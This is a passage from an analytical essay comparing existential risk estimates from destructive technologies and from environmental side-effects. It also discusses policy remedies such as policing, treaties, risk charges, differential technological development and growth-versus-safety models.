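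Ord has two reasons to worry less about the climate. First, people have lowered the risk by cutting emissions. Many of the direst predictions assumed the highest of four standard emissions scenarios, and the world is now heading for somewhere between the lowest two. Second, research on climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide doubled from its pre-industrial level, has shown that the risk was lower all along. When Ord wrote his book, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) thought sensitivity was likely to be between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher figure. The panel has since narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C, and thinks it 95 per cent likely that the true figure is below 5°C.

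On nuclear war, Ord cites Russia's invasion of Ukraine and notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026. The MacArthur Foundation had also stopped funding work on nuclear peace, after providing about 45 per cent of the field's money. Ord's 2020 estimate was low partly because there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. He now expects the arsenals to grow, perhaps a great deal.

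### Tournaments, surveys and reviews

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together subject experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022. "Catastrophe" meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a population below 5,000. The median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

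The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered pathogen to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered pandemics were 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Their ratios of the two risks therefore differ by a factor of about 250.

Their ranking also changed with the size of the disaster. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. The tournament did not ask for a separate estimate for climate change, so its results cannot show whether either group thought side-effects were less dangerous than weapons.

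*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews research on what could kill everyone and cites two surveys. In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent. In a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad.

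A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks over the next 30 years. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) carried it out at the research organization RAND and published it as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. They report probabilities for some events, such as a nuclear war, but do not estimate how likely each event is to end humanity.

The table puts the figures together. Engineered pandemics appear under destructive power, although Ord's figure also covers accidents.

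| Who, when and how | What the figures estimate | Destructive power | Side-effects | AI (not wholly either kind) | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020, personal judgement | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | Nuclear war 0.1%; engineered pandemic 3.3% | Climate change 0.1%; other environmental damage 0.1% | 10% | 17% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022, median | Extinction by 2100 | Nuclear war 0.074%; engineered pathogen 0.01% | Not asked | 0.38% | 1% |
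| Tournament experts, 2022, median | Extinction by 2100 | Nuclear war 0.55% | Not asked | 3% | 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022, median | Death of over 10% of humanity, by 2100 | Nuclear war 4% | Not asked | 2.1% | 9% |
| Risk specialists, 2008, survey | Extinction before 2100 | – | – | – | 19% |
| Willis and colleagues, 2024, evidence review | Chance of the event itself | Nuclear war this century: from negligible to over 80% | Warming above 4°C: under 1% | No figure | No figure |
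| ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025, literature review | Extinction | Nuclear war unlikely to cause it directly; engineered pathogens from "extremely low" to 3.3% | Direct path from environmental damage implausible | Experts disagree | No figure |

Estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they can describe different stages of a disaster. If a nuclear war had a 40 per cent chance of happening this century and a 1 in 400 chance of ruining humanity's future if it did, the existential risk from nuclear war would be 0.1 per cent, which matches Ord's estimate.

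The same check makes Ord's 2020 figure of 0.1 per cent for climate change look high. If warming above 4°C has a 1 per cent chance, it would need a 1 in 10 chance of permanently ruining humanity's future to produce that much risk. Less severe warming could add to the risk, but Willis and colleagues do not consider a rise of 2°C catastrophic on a global scale.

### Why side-effects usually get lower estimates

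Humanity would count as extinct under the tournament's definition only if it lost all but about one person in 1.6 million. ÓhÉigeartaigh stresses that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to reach people in nearly every environment on Earth and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. Pollution and depletion usually harm some places more than others. Heat that made farming impossible in the tropics could leave it possible in Canada or Tasmania, and a few thousand people surviving in one such place would be enough to prevent extinction.

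Slow damage also gives people time to move, change their crops or cut their emissions, as they have partly done already. If they failed and economies collapsed, they would burn less fuel, so the damage would tend to limit its own cause, although carbon dioxide already in the air would keep warming the planet. Climate change also involves no attacker who could search for survivors, as someone trying to kill everyone could.

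Suppose environmental damage halved the world's population every 25 years. The loss would pass Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent within about six years. The population would fall from today's 8 billion to 500 million after a century, and below 5,000 after roughly 500 years.

This is a good reason to expect fewer extinctions from side effects in the next century, but it also biases the estimates. A forecaster asked about extinction by 2100 could give a near-zero probability to a decline that was certain to kill everyone by 2600. Ord's wider definition would include such a decline if it became irreversible within the hundred years his estimates cover.

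Refuges offer less protection against a pollutant that spreads everywhere. ÓhÉigeartaigh mentions chemicals that interfere with hormones, which some researchers have linked to falling fertility. He thinks it premature to treat them as an extinction threat, but calls for more research. Biotechnology could also produce something that spreads as widely. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in existing life. Such bacteria might escape predators and immune systems, and so infect people, animals and plants in places that an ordinary epidemic would not reach.

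Evidence suggests that humanity would survive other kinds of environmental damage. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a 2018 review by Kareiva and Carranza, who found growing scepticism that biodiversity loss threatens humanity's existence. They argued that civilization would survive except in unlikely circumstances, such as the loss of 90 per cent of biodiversity. However, a much smaller loss could still make the world much poorer and hungrier.

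### Reasons to think the estimates too low

In *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Luke Kemp and ten colleagues challenged the low estimates of the risk from climate change. They called the worst possible outcomes of climate change "dangerously unexplored" and cited evidence that IPCC reports pay less attention to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood deserves. They wanted researchers to study how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might combine, because studying each separately could miss the worst outcomes.

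Climate change, a side-effect of emissions, could also affect the risk from destructive power. "Climate Endgame" projects that with high emissions and rapid population growth, about 2 billion people could live in areas with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million when it was published. Chi Xu, a co-author, pointed out that the heat would directly affect two nuclear powers and seven laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens.

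ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes a physical possibility that scientists have not ruled out. In one model, low-lying clouds break up once carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times the present level, which adds another 8°C of warming. The modellers acknowledged large uncertainties, and the world is less likely to reach that level now that emissions are on course to stay well below the highest scenario.

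*Climate Endgame* gives a good reason for more research but weaker evidence that the risk of extinction is high. If few scientists have looked for a path from warming to extinction, their failure to find one is less reassuring than it would be after a thorough search. The same is true of engineered pandemics, though, and in that case Ord treats ignorance as a reason for concern. He has some justification for treating the two risks differently, because life has survived hot climates before, while nobody has experience of the pathogens that future laboratories might make.

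A second challenge comes from research on planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, such as the climate and the supply of fresh water. The *Planetary Health Check* of 2025, led by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, found that people had crossed seven of the nine limits, most recently the one for ocean acidification. Only the ozone layer and the amount of fine particles in the air were still within their limits.

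Crossing a boundary means that the risk of serious damage has started to rise, not that the damage has become irreversible. The atmosphere passed the carbon dioxide boundary of 350 parts per million in the late 1980s, and much of the harm may still be to come, as in the earlier example of the sink. But the number of boundaries crossed is a poor guide to the probability of extinction, which the framework was never meant to estimate.

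The third, older challenge comes from *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used a computer model called World3 to study how population, industry, food, pollution and resources affect each other. In several scenarios, population and production grew beyond what the planet could support and then fell sharply.

Gaya Herrington compared four World3 scenarios with real data in *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021). Of the two that fitted best, one assumes twice the original stock of resources and ends in collapse because of pollution, and the other assumes rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The worst fit was a scenario in which people deliberately limit growth and the world stabilizes. In 2023, Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3 to match recent data and again found growth followed by collapse, with most of the peaks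 a little higher and a few years later than in the 1972 version.

These tests support the model less than they seem to. The scenarios stay close together until about 2020, so it is hard to tell from earlier data which one the world is following. World3 also treats non-renewable resources as a single stock, which leaves little room for the kind of substitution that helped Julian Simon win his wager with Paul Ehrlich. Even when the model projects a collapse, several billion people are still alive in 2100, so it does not forecast extinction, though such a collapse could easily meet Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation.

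### Environmental damage as a risk factor

A danger that is unlikely to kill everyone by itself could still make other dangers worse. In *The Precipice*, Ord calls such a condition a risk factor. He measures its contribution by asking how much lower the total risk of existential catastrophe would be without it:

contribution of a factor = (total risk as things stand) − (total risk without the factor)

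His main example is war between great powers. He guessed that about a tenth of all existential risk over the next century would disappear if people knew that no such war would happen. A tenth of his total estimate of 1 in 6 is about 1.7 per cent, far more than the 0.1 per cent he gave for nuclear war. The figure for great-power war is higher because such a war could also lead governments to build new weapons or take more risks with AI.

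Climate change could work in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe directly. Suppose also that all other dangers have a combined risk of 10 per cent if warming is mild and 12.5 per cent if it is severe, and that severe warming has a 20 per cent chance of happening. The average risk from the other dangers is then 10.5 per cent, so climate change indirectly adds half a percentage point, five times its direct contribution. Even if severe warming raised the other risks only to 10.5 per cent, its indirect contribution would equal the direct one.

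That half a percentage point should not be added to existing estimates for war and pandemics. A forecaster who expects droughts to cause conflict has presumably already allowed for this in the figure for nuclear war. The half point is the part of the existing total that people could avoid by preventing severe warming.

The result also depends on how large the other risks are. If they totalled 1 per cent, the superforecasters' figure for extinction from all causes, the same severe warming would indirectly add 0.05 of a percentage point, half its direct contribution. People who doubt that weapons and AI are very dangerous therefore have less reason to see climate change mainly as a risk factor.

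Climate change and biodiversity loss, which Torres calls "context risks", are risk factors in Ord's sense. Torres expects ecoterrorism and apocalyptic terrorism to grow in the coming decades. In the earlier calculation, this would raise p, the chance that a person with access to a weapon uses it. Natural dangers could get worse too, because a country struggling to feed itself might not pay for a mission to deflect an asteroid.

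Past mass extinctions offer some support for the idea that combined stresses are worse than separate ones. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs struck after enormous volcanic eruptions in India had already damaged the environment. The earlier mass extinction at the end of the Permian period involved warming, acidic oceans and a loss of oxygen from the water. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some of these interactions took thousands of years, so they are an uncertain guide to what might happen in a century.

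Destructive power can also be a risk factor. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but he expects it to leave survivors much less able to deal with other threats. He cites models in which a war between India and Pakistan kills over 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States kills over 5 billion, mostly through famine. Another team predicts much less soot and a milder outcome. If the higher figures are right, billions of people would still survive, but they would have few working hospitals or laboratories to deal with the next pandemic.

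### How weak the evidence is

Researchers know most about natural risks. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of humans and their ancestors to calculate that the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. This figure may not fully apply to modern civilization, which has new weaknesses. No similar record exists for engineered viruses, advanced AI or a world several degrees warmer.

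ÓhÉigeartaigh says reliable estimates are hard to make because some disasters are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some have never happened, and some involve several dangers that affect each other in complicated ways. He thinks it is reasonable to treat Ord's figures as partly guesswork, and notes that the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the ones for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

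Ord warned readers to treat his figures as correct only to the nearest order of magnitude, since each could easily be three times too high or too low. According to the forum post, even this may overstate their precision. Ord's total is close to the 19 per cent from the 2008 survey, but the agreement is weak support for either number because the people who study these risks read each other's work.

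Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters in the tournament changed the other group's views much in four months of discussion, though they had incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have agreed about some common cause, such as weak international cooperation, or they may have tended to be pessimistic in general.

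The two groups also differed in ways largely unrelated to expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement already worry about existential risk. Only 14 biology experts completed the first survey on pathogens, and seven completed the last. The superforecasters had earned their reputation by forecasting at most two years ahead, so nobody knows how well they predict events decades away.

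Small probabilities are especially hard to express. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude, according to a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. Grilo (2024) found in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* that 10 out of 161 tournament participants had put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at exactly zero, which no amount of evidence could justify.

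People have repeated the figures despite such doubts. *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) mentions that the Australian politician Andrew Leigh quoted Ord's total in a speech in Melbourne.

Willis and colleagues did not make probabilities the main result of their assessment because they had too little evidence for many of them, and thought that ranking such different processes by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They have medium confidence in what researchers know about how societies recover from catastrophes, because history provides some examples, but low confidence in what anyone knows about how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilization or whether the survivors would recover.

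## What each kind of risk asks of policy

Nobody knows whether weapons or side-effects are more likely to ruin humanity's future, but governments might still need to deal with them differently. Good police work might catch a terrorist making a virus, and a fuel tax might persuade drivers to burn less fuel, but neither measure would do much about the other danger. If every case were like these two, a government would have good reason to identify the kind of danger it faced before choosing a remedy.

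### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable civilization: restricting technology, changing what people want, preventing crime far more reliably, and building institutions that can make states cooperate. He expects the first two to give only limited protection, so he concentrates on preventive policing and global governance.

Bostrom proposes preventive policing as the answer to Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which small groups can cause mass destruction. Police would have to watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. The threat of punishment would not deter the apocalyptic residual, and secrecy and bans on ingredients could fail, as they do in his "easy nukes" scenario.

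Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" to show how far such policing might go. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record in all directions. AI programs analyse the recordings as they arrive and alert a human officer to anything suspicious. The officer can ask the wearer to explain, or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that covering the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 a person each year.

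The same system would do little about a Type-2a vulnerability, such as a safe first strike, because the government running the police would also be launching the missiles. Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could even make wars worse. The bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. He looks instead to a global institution that could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and could send inspectors to check. The institution might keep some weapons itself, in case a state secretly built more.

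Emissions are a Type-2b problem. Perfect surveillance would let a state catch everyone who broke its environmental laws, but it would not make the state pass such laws. Emissions also need less surveillance than attacks do. They take years to build up, so inspectors can fine polluters afterwards, and a few can escape without much harm. If a tenth of drivers dodged a fuel tax, emissions would fall by slightly less than the government had planned, whereas a tenth of the attackers in "moderately easy bio-doom" could destroy civilization if they evaded the police.

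| Type of vulnerability | Bostrom's main remedy | What perfect policing within each state would achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1: small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing | It would stop the attacks, provided that every state took part |
| Type-2a: powerful states have reasons to attack | Global governance | Little, because governments themselves would attack |
| Type-2b: many people each do slight damage | Global governance | It would enforce environmental laws, but only where states had passed them |
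| Type-0: a technology has a hidden danger | More caution and risk assessment | Nothing until somebody discovered the danger |

Either kind of risk, from destructive power or from side-effects, can call for policing or for global governance. A nuclear first strike is a clear case of destructive power, but preventing one requires cooperation between states, as cutting emissions does. The escape of a virus from a laboratory is a harmful side-effect, but a government would reduce the risk by inspecting laboratories, which might also catch a terrorist. The choice of remedy depends mainly on whether the people who create the danger answer to an authority that wants to stop them.

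Some dangers need both remedies. If one person could make a virus that killed billions, every state would have to police its own citizens. A state that refused, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, would endanger the whole world while bearing only part of the risk. Its weak policing would be a negative externality, even though any attack would be deliberate.

The origin of a danger also matters less once a disaster has begun. A faster response to outbreaks, for example, would help whether terrorists released the virus or it escaped by accident. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise governments to divide their budgets between preventing catastrophes, responding to them and helping humanity survive them.

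### Changing what people want

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed is uncertain by several factors of ten. By the same reasoning, policing would have to be very effective to reduce the risk much.

Suppose 7,700 people would attack, as in the earlier calculation, and that a new weapon has made civilization vulnerable to them. The number of attackers needed could be anything from 1 to 7,700. If each tenfold range is equally likely, dividing the number of attackers by k removes this share of the risk:

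share removed = log k / log 7,700

Halving the number of attackers would remove just under 8 per cent of the risk. Even stopping 99 per cent of them would remove only about half of it, which helps explain why Bostrom wants policing to be almost perfect. These results depend heavily on the assumption that each tenfold range is equally likely. If every number from 1 to 7,700 were equally likely instead, halving the attackers would halve the risk. Bostrom's assumption seems more reasonable for an unknown weapon, because nobody can say even roughly how deadly it would be.

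The argument also applies only when there are many potential attackers. When a technology is new, perhaps only 10,000 specialists can use it, and they probably include no attackers. Better screening of job applicants might halve the chance that they include one, which would also halve the risk if one attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom thinks screening could give people a few more years to prepare other defences before the technology spread.

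Changing motives could help more with Type-2a, because only a few governments need to change. Bostrom points out that a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. In the earlier game, a state without a secure second strike did better by attacking if it thought its rival was more than 20 per cent likely to attack. If each government put that chance at 1 per cent, its expected loss would be 1 from waiting and 10.5 from striking, so both would wait even though their weapons were as dangerous as before.

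It would be much harder to change the motives of the billions of people who cause a Type-2b disaster. Even if they were willing to give up twice the share of their income to avoid harming others, that would prevent only a narrow range of disasters, so governments usually try to change what the harmful action costs.

### Taxes, quotas and treaties

A tax makes polluters pay for the harm they cause other people. The factory owner in the earlier example would respond to such a tax by fitting his filter or finding a cheaper way to stop the smoke. A quota limits how much people can pollute, and a government may let them trade permits so that those who can cut pollution cheaply cut more of it.

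The choice between a tax and a quota matters when nobody knows how much it will cost to cut pollution. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. Suppose a shared sink can absorb 100 units of waste a year. A tax might bring emissions down to 90 units if cuts are cheap, but only to 120 if they are expensive. A quota of 100 would protect the sink in either case, though it might cost industry far more than expected. Quotas are therefore safer when harm rises sharply beyond some point. If harm rises gradually, a tax can avoid very expensive cuts that do little good.

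There is no world government to impose either measure, so states have to agree on treaties. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, because a country can refuse to join, or join and break its promises. He criticizes the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as too generous, but thinks tighter limits would not work without better enforcement.

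One way to enforce a treaty is to restrict trade with countries that stay out. Suppose a country would have to spend 100 on emissions cuts and would receive only 10 of the benefit itself. It would lose 90 by joining, so it stays out. If the members' trade restrictions would cost it 120, joining is cheaper. But the members would also lose trade, so outsiders might not believe the threat. Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack legitimacy as well as credibility. He recommends breaking the problem into linked agreements on individual gases and sectors, so that each agreement could use the enforcement that suits it.

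### Why a known threshold helps

Countries may need less enforcement if they know exactly how much pollution would cause a catastrophe. An example with invented numbers shows why. Ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 1 per unit, and a catastrophe would cost each of them 30. The table shows what happens if the countries promise enough cuts to be certain of avoiding it.

| Total cuts needed to avoid catastrophe | Cuts promised by each country | What a country saves by cutting one unit less | How much its own expected loss rises |
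|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 100 units | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| Between 90 and 110 units, all equally likely | 11 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Between 50 and 150 units, all equally likely | 15 | 1 | 0.3 |

Economists call the situation in the top row a coordination game. No country would break its promise if it expected the others to keep theirs, because it would save 1 but lose 30 in the catastrophe that followed. A country that expected the others to do nothing would not act either, since it could not prevent the catastrophe alone. The treaty's main purpose is therefore to convince each country that the others will act.

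In the bottom row, cutting one unit less adds only one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The country saves 1 and its own expected loss rises by 0.3, but the combined expected loss of the ten countries rises by 3. Each country is tempted to cut less, even though all would be better off if they all kept their promises. This is a prisoners' dilemma, the same kind of problem Hardin's herdsmen face. In this example, cooperation starts to break down when the range of uncertainty is wider than 30 units.

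Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, reached a similar result in a more general model. If countries know the threshold and have much to gain by avoiding it, treaties can easily coordinate them. If they have less to gain, treaties usually produce only modest cuts. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not change these results, but uncertainty about the threshold normally causes cooperation to collapse. In the working-paper version, Barrett (2012) adds that it makes little difference whether extreme thresholds are very unlikely or only fairly unlikely.

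In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg tested the theory on groups of people. Fear of a known threshold made successful cooperation almost certain, but cooperation collapsed when the players did not know where the threshold was. Barrett ran a similar game shortly before the 2015 Paris climate agreement, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players agreed on a goal, made pledges and put poker chips representing emission cuts into a shared pot. They knew only a range for the number of chips needed to avoid catastrophe.

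Barrett believes uncertainty can weaken an agreement at every stage. In the abstract for his Stockholm Resilience Centre seminar, *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), he warns that states may know the best target but propose a weaker one, pledge less than the proposed target requires, and then do less than they pledged.

An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. According to a review of the experiments in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Laboratory players risk only small sums, while governments negotiate for decades and can punish each other in other ways, so the experiments are better evidence about incentives than about what any particular treaty will achieve. They still suggest that research to locate a threshold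 could help negotiators more than further research on how bad crossing it would be.

### When the person responsible cannot pay

Legal liability works poorly for the worst accidents because nobody can lose more than they own, as with the laboratory in the earlier example. If a laboratory's mistake killed everyone, there would be no court and nobody to compensate.

Charging for the risk itself could avoid this problem. If the laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, a government could charge it $10 million every year, whether or not a virus escaped. The laboratory would never have to pay $10 trillion, and it would save money by installing any safety system that cost less than the resulting cut in the charge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest insurance as another way to make people account for the expected cost of accidents. But an insurer that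 also could not pay $10 trillion would have little reason to charge for the whole risk.

The charge is only as accurate as the estimate it is based on. If the true chance of an escape were one in 100,000 a year, the laboratory should pay $100 million instead of $10 million. Experience would not reveal the mistake, because a laboratory with either level of risk would probably operate for a thousand years without starting a pandemic. A government with so little evidence might instead require particular safety equipment or forbid the most dangerous experiments.

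Extinction is even harder to price. If a government counted only the 8 billion people alive today and valued each life at $1 million, it would charge $8 million for a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Counting future generations could raise the charge so much that nobody would pay it, which would amount to a ban.

People who would die in a disaster they caused have some reason to be careful, but not nearly enough. Suppose a scientist would accept a one-in-a-million chance of death for $10,000. He would run an experiment with that chance of killing everyone for the same sum, even though it would kill 8,000 people in expectation. The risk of death would not deter terrorists who wanted to die, but a charge on companies that sell laboratory equipment might persuade those companies to check their customers.

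Punishing people for creating risks can also encourage them to hide what they have done. If a laboratory is fined heavily whenever it reports a small leak, its director may stop reporting leaks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think people should face more blame for creating catastrophic risks and for concealing them, but this would work only with effective enforcement. A regulator could, for example, inspect laboratories without warning and fine them much more for hiding a leak than for having one.

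### Which technologies come first

Governments might also reduce both kinds of danger by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He does not want to stop invention altogether, because he thinks this would be almost impossible and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

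Delaying dangerous techniques and speeding up defences could help even if people will eventually invent everything possible. Suppose a dangerous technique arrives 15 years before the defence against it, and each year without the defence carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is about 26 per cent. If researchers delayed the technique by five years and produced the defence five years sooner, the gap would shrink to five years and the risk to about 10 per cent.

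To reduce the danger from destructive power, Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs. He would rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a machine to do it. He wants faster progress on detecting disease outbreaks and secret weapons programmes.

The equivalent for side-effects is to make harmless alternatives cheaper. Unlike defences against attackers, this gives the people causing the harm a reason to stop. If solar power costs less than coal, an electricity company can save money by switching, whether or not its government has signed a treaty. A vaccine may stop one virus from spreading, but it gives a terrorist no reason to stop looking for another.

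People need some idea of which technologies are dangerous before they invent them. Bostrom's urn does not allow this, because the colour of each ball is a surprise. He therefore suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which give clues to their colours, and that strings connect some of them, so that pulling out one ball brings others with it.

Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies, like the "tech tree" in a computer game that shows which inventions lead to which. They could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He compares these researchers to a car mechanic, who can repair a car without a complete description of its thousands of parts because he knows what each group of parts does. Some people think such a map is impossible. Ćirković replies that experts have often been wrong about what people could achieve. Some experts said, for example,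 that nobody would ever fly from New York to Paris.

This shows that experts can be too pessimistic, but not that anyone could make a useful map. A mechanic works on cars that already exist, whereas a map of future technology would have to include discoveries nobody has made. A good map might also help someone looking for a weapon, much as Szilard could not explain the danger of easy nukes without revealing how to make them.

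Bostrom sees differential development mainly as a way to gain time. It would not solve the problem if destruction were permanently easier than defence.

### Whether slower growth would be safer

If new technology creates danger, slowing down all economic growth might seem the cautious choice. Two economists have argued that it could instead make catastrophe more likely. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, models the hazard rate, the chance of an existential catastrophe in a short period, as

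hazard = constant × C^ε / H^β

Here C is the world's total consumption and H is its total output of safety goods, which include pollution controls and better locks on nuclear weapons. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly C and H, respectively, affect the hazard. If C and H both double, the hazard is multiplied by 2^(ε − β). It halves if ε is 1 and β is 2, and doubles if ε is 2 and β is 1. The model covers both weapons and side-effects without distinguishing between them.

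Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, developed the argument with a simpler formula:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β

A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume. They consume a fraction x of this and give up the rest for safety. In the paper's numerical example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people spend nothing on safety, the hazard doubles. If they instead consume the same amount as before, x falls to a half and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × ¼, so it halves.

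Richer people have more reason to choose safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have a better life to lose. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a planner who weighs consumption against safety spends nothing on safety at first, so the hazard rises. Later the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality rose and then fell as countries grew richer. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough.

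*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites some evidence that societies "pivot to safety" as they become richer. The share of spending that goes on health has risen dramatically, and so has research on alternative energy. The energy research is the better evidence, because people who buy health care get most of the benefit themselves, whereas a country that prevents a global catastrophe shares the benefit with everyone.

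The case for speed depends on a distinction between state risk, which comes from having a dangerous technology, and transition risk, which comes from developing a new one. Nuclear arsenals create state risk, because a war could start in any year. If humanity has to pass through a period with a 0.1 per cent annual chance of catastrophe, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent over 100 years and 4.9 per cent over 50. If growth stopped for good during that period and the annual risk stayed the same, the chance of surviving another 10,000 years would be about one in 22,000. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner concludes that stagnation is risky and that growth leads to safety.

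The first test of an atomic bomb created transition risk. If humanity performs ten experiments that each have a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, the total risk is about 9.6 per cent, whether the experiments take ten years or a hundred. Cancelling the experiments would avoid the risk, but slowing them down would not.

Moving quickly could also make each experiment more dangerous, for example by leaving less time for checks. If the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth raises transition risk while lowering state risk, according to a passage from a newer version of the growth paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. An intermediate growth rate may then be safest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at 1 per cent growth the total state risk is 10 per cent and the transition risk is 2.5 per cent. Doubling the growth rate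 halves the state risk and doubles the transition risk, so each becomes 5 per cent and their sum falls from 12.5 to 10 per cent. Doubling it again brings the sum back to 12.5 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI. Slower progress would leave people exposed to each generation of systems for longer, but might give researchers more time to make the systems safe. In one scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent, but would fall to 50 per cent if safety research halved the hazard at every stage. Whether slowing down helps therefore depends on how productive the extra safety research would be.

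Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model has an important weakness in dealing with negative externalities. It assumes that a single planner chooses how much the whole world spends on safety, so no country can leave the cost to others. Wealth would not necessarily solve this free-rider problem, because a rich herdsman still keeps all the profit from an extra animal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) accepts that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, makes a similar point about weapons. States may spend money on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however much their citizens already consume.

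Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth is fatal because safety improves at a fixed pace that growth cannot change. If technology advances slowly enough, humanity may survive, but faster progress makes catastrophe certain. International institutions might also develop at a pace that growth cannot change, since greater wealth does not necessarily help countries reach agreement sooner.

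The model therefore gives good reason to doubt that slowing every technology equally would help, but it does not show that growth is safe, and it does not count against slowing only the dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

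### The risk of permanent tyranny

Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft leaves out the danger that authoritarian rule might spread irreversibly worldwide. That danger is also the most serious objection to Bostrom's proposals for policing and global governance. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration* describes what Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global totalitarian government uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. With no rivals abroad or rebels at home, such a government might last for ever.

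Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots prevent rebellions, and that people who knew they were being recorded might be afraid to say anything unusual. He also acknowledges that a world government would leave no other countries to try a different system, so if a harmful ideology came to dominate it, political progress might end for good.

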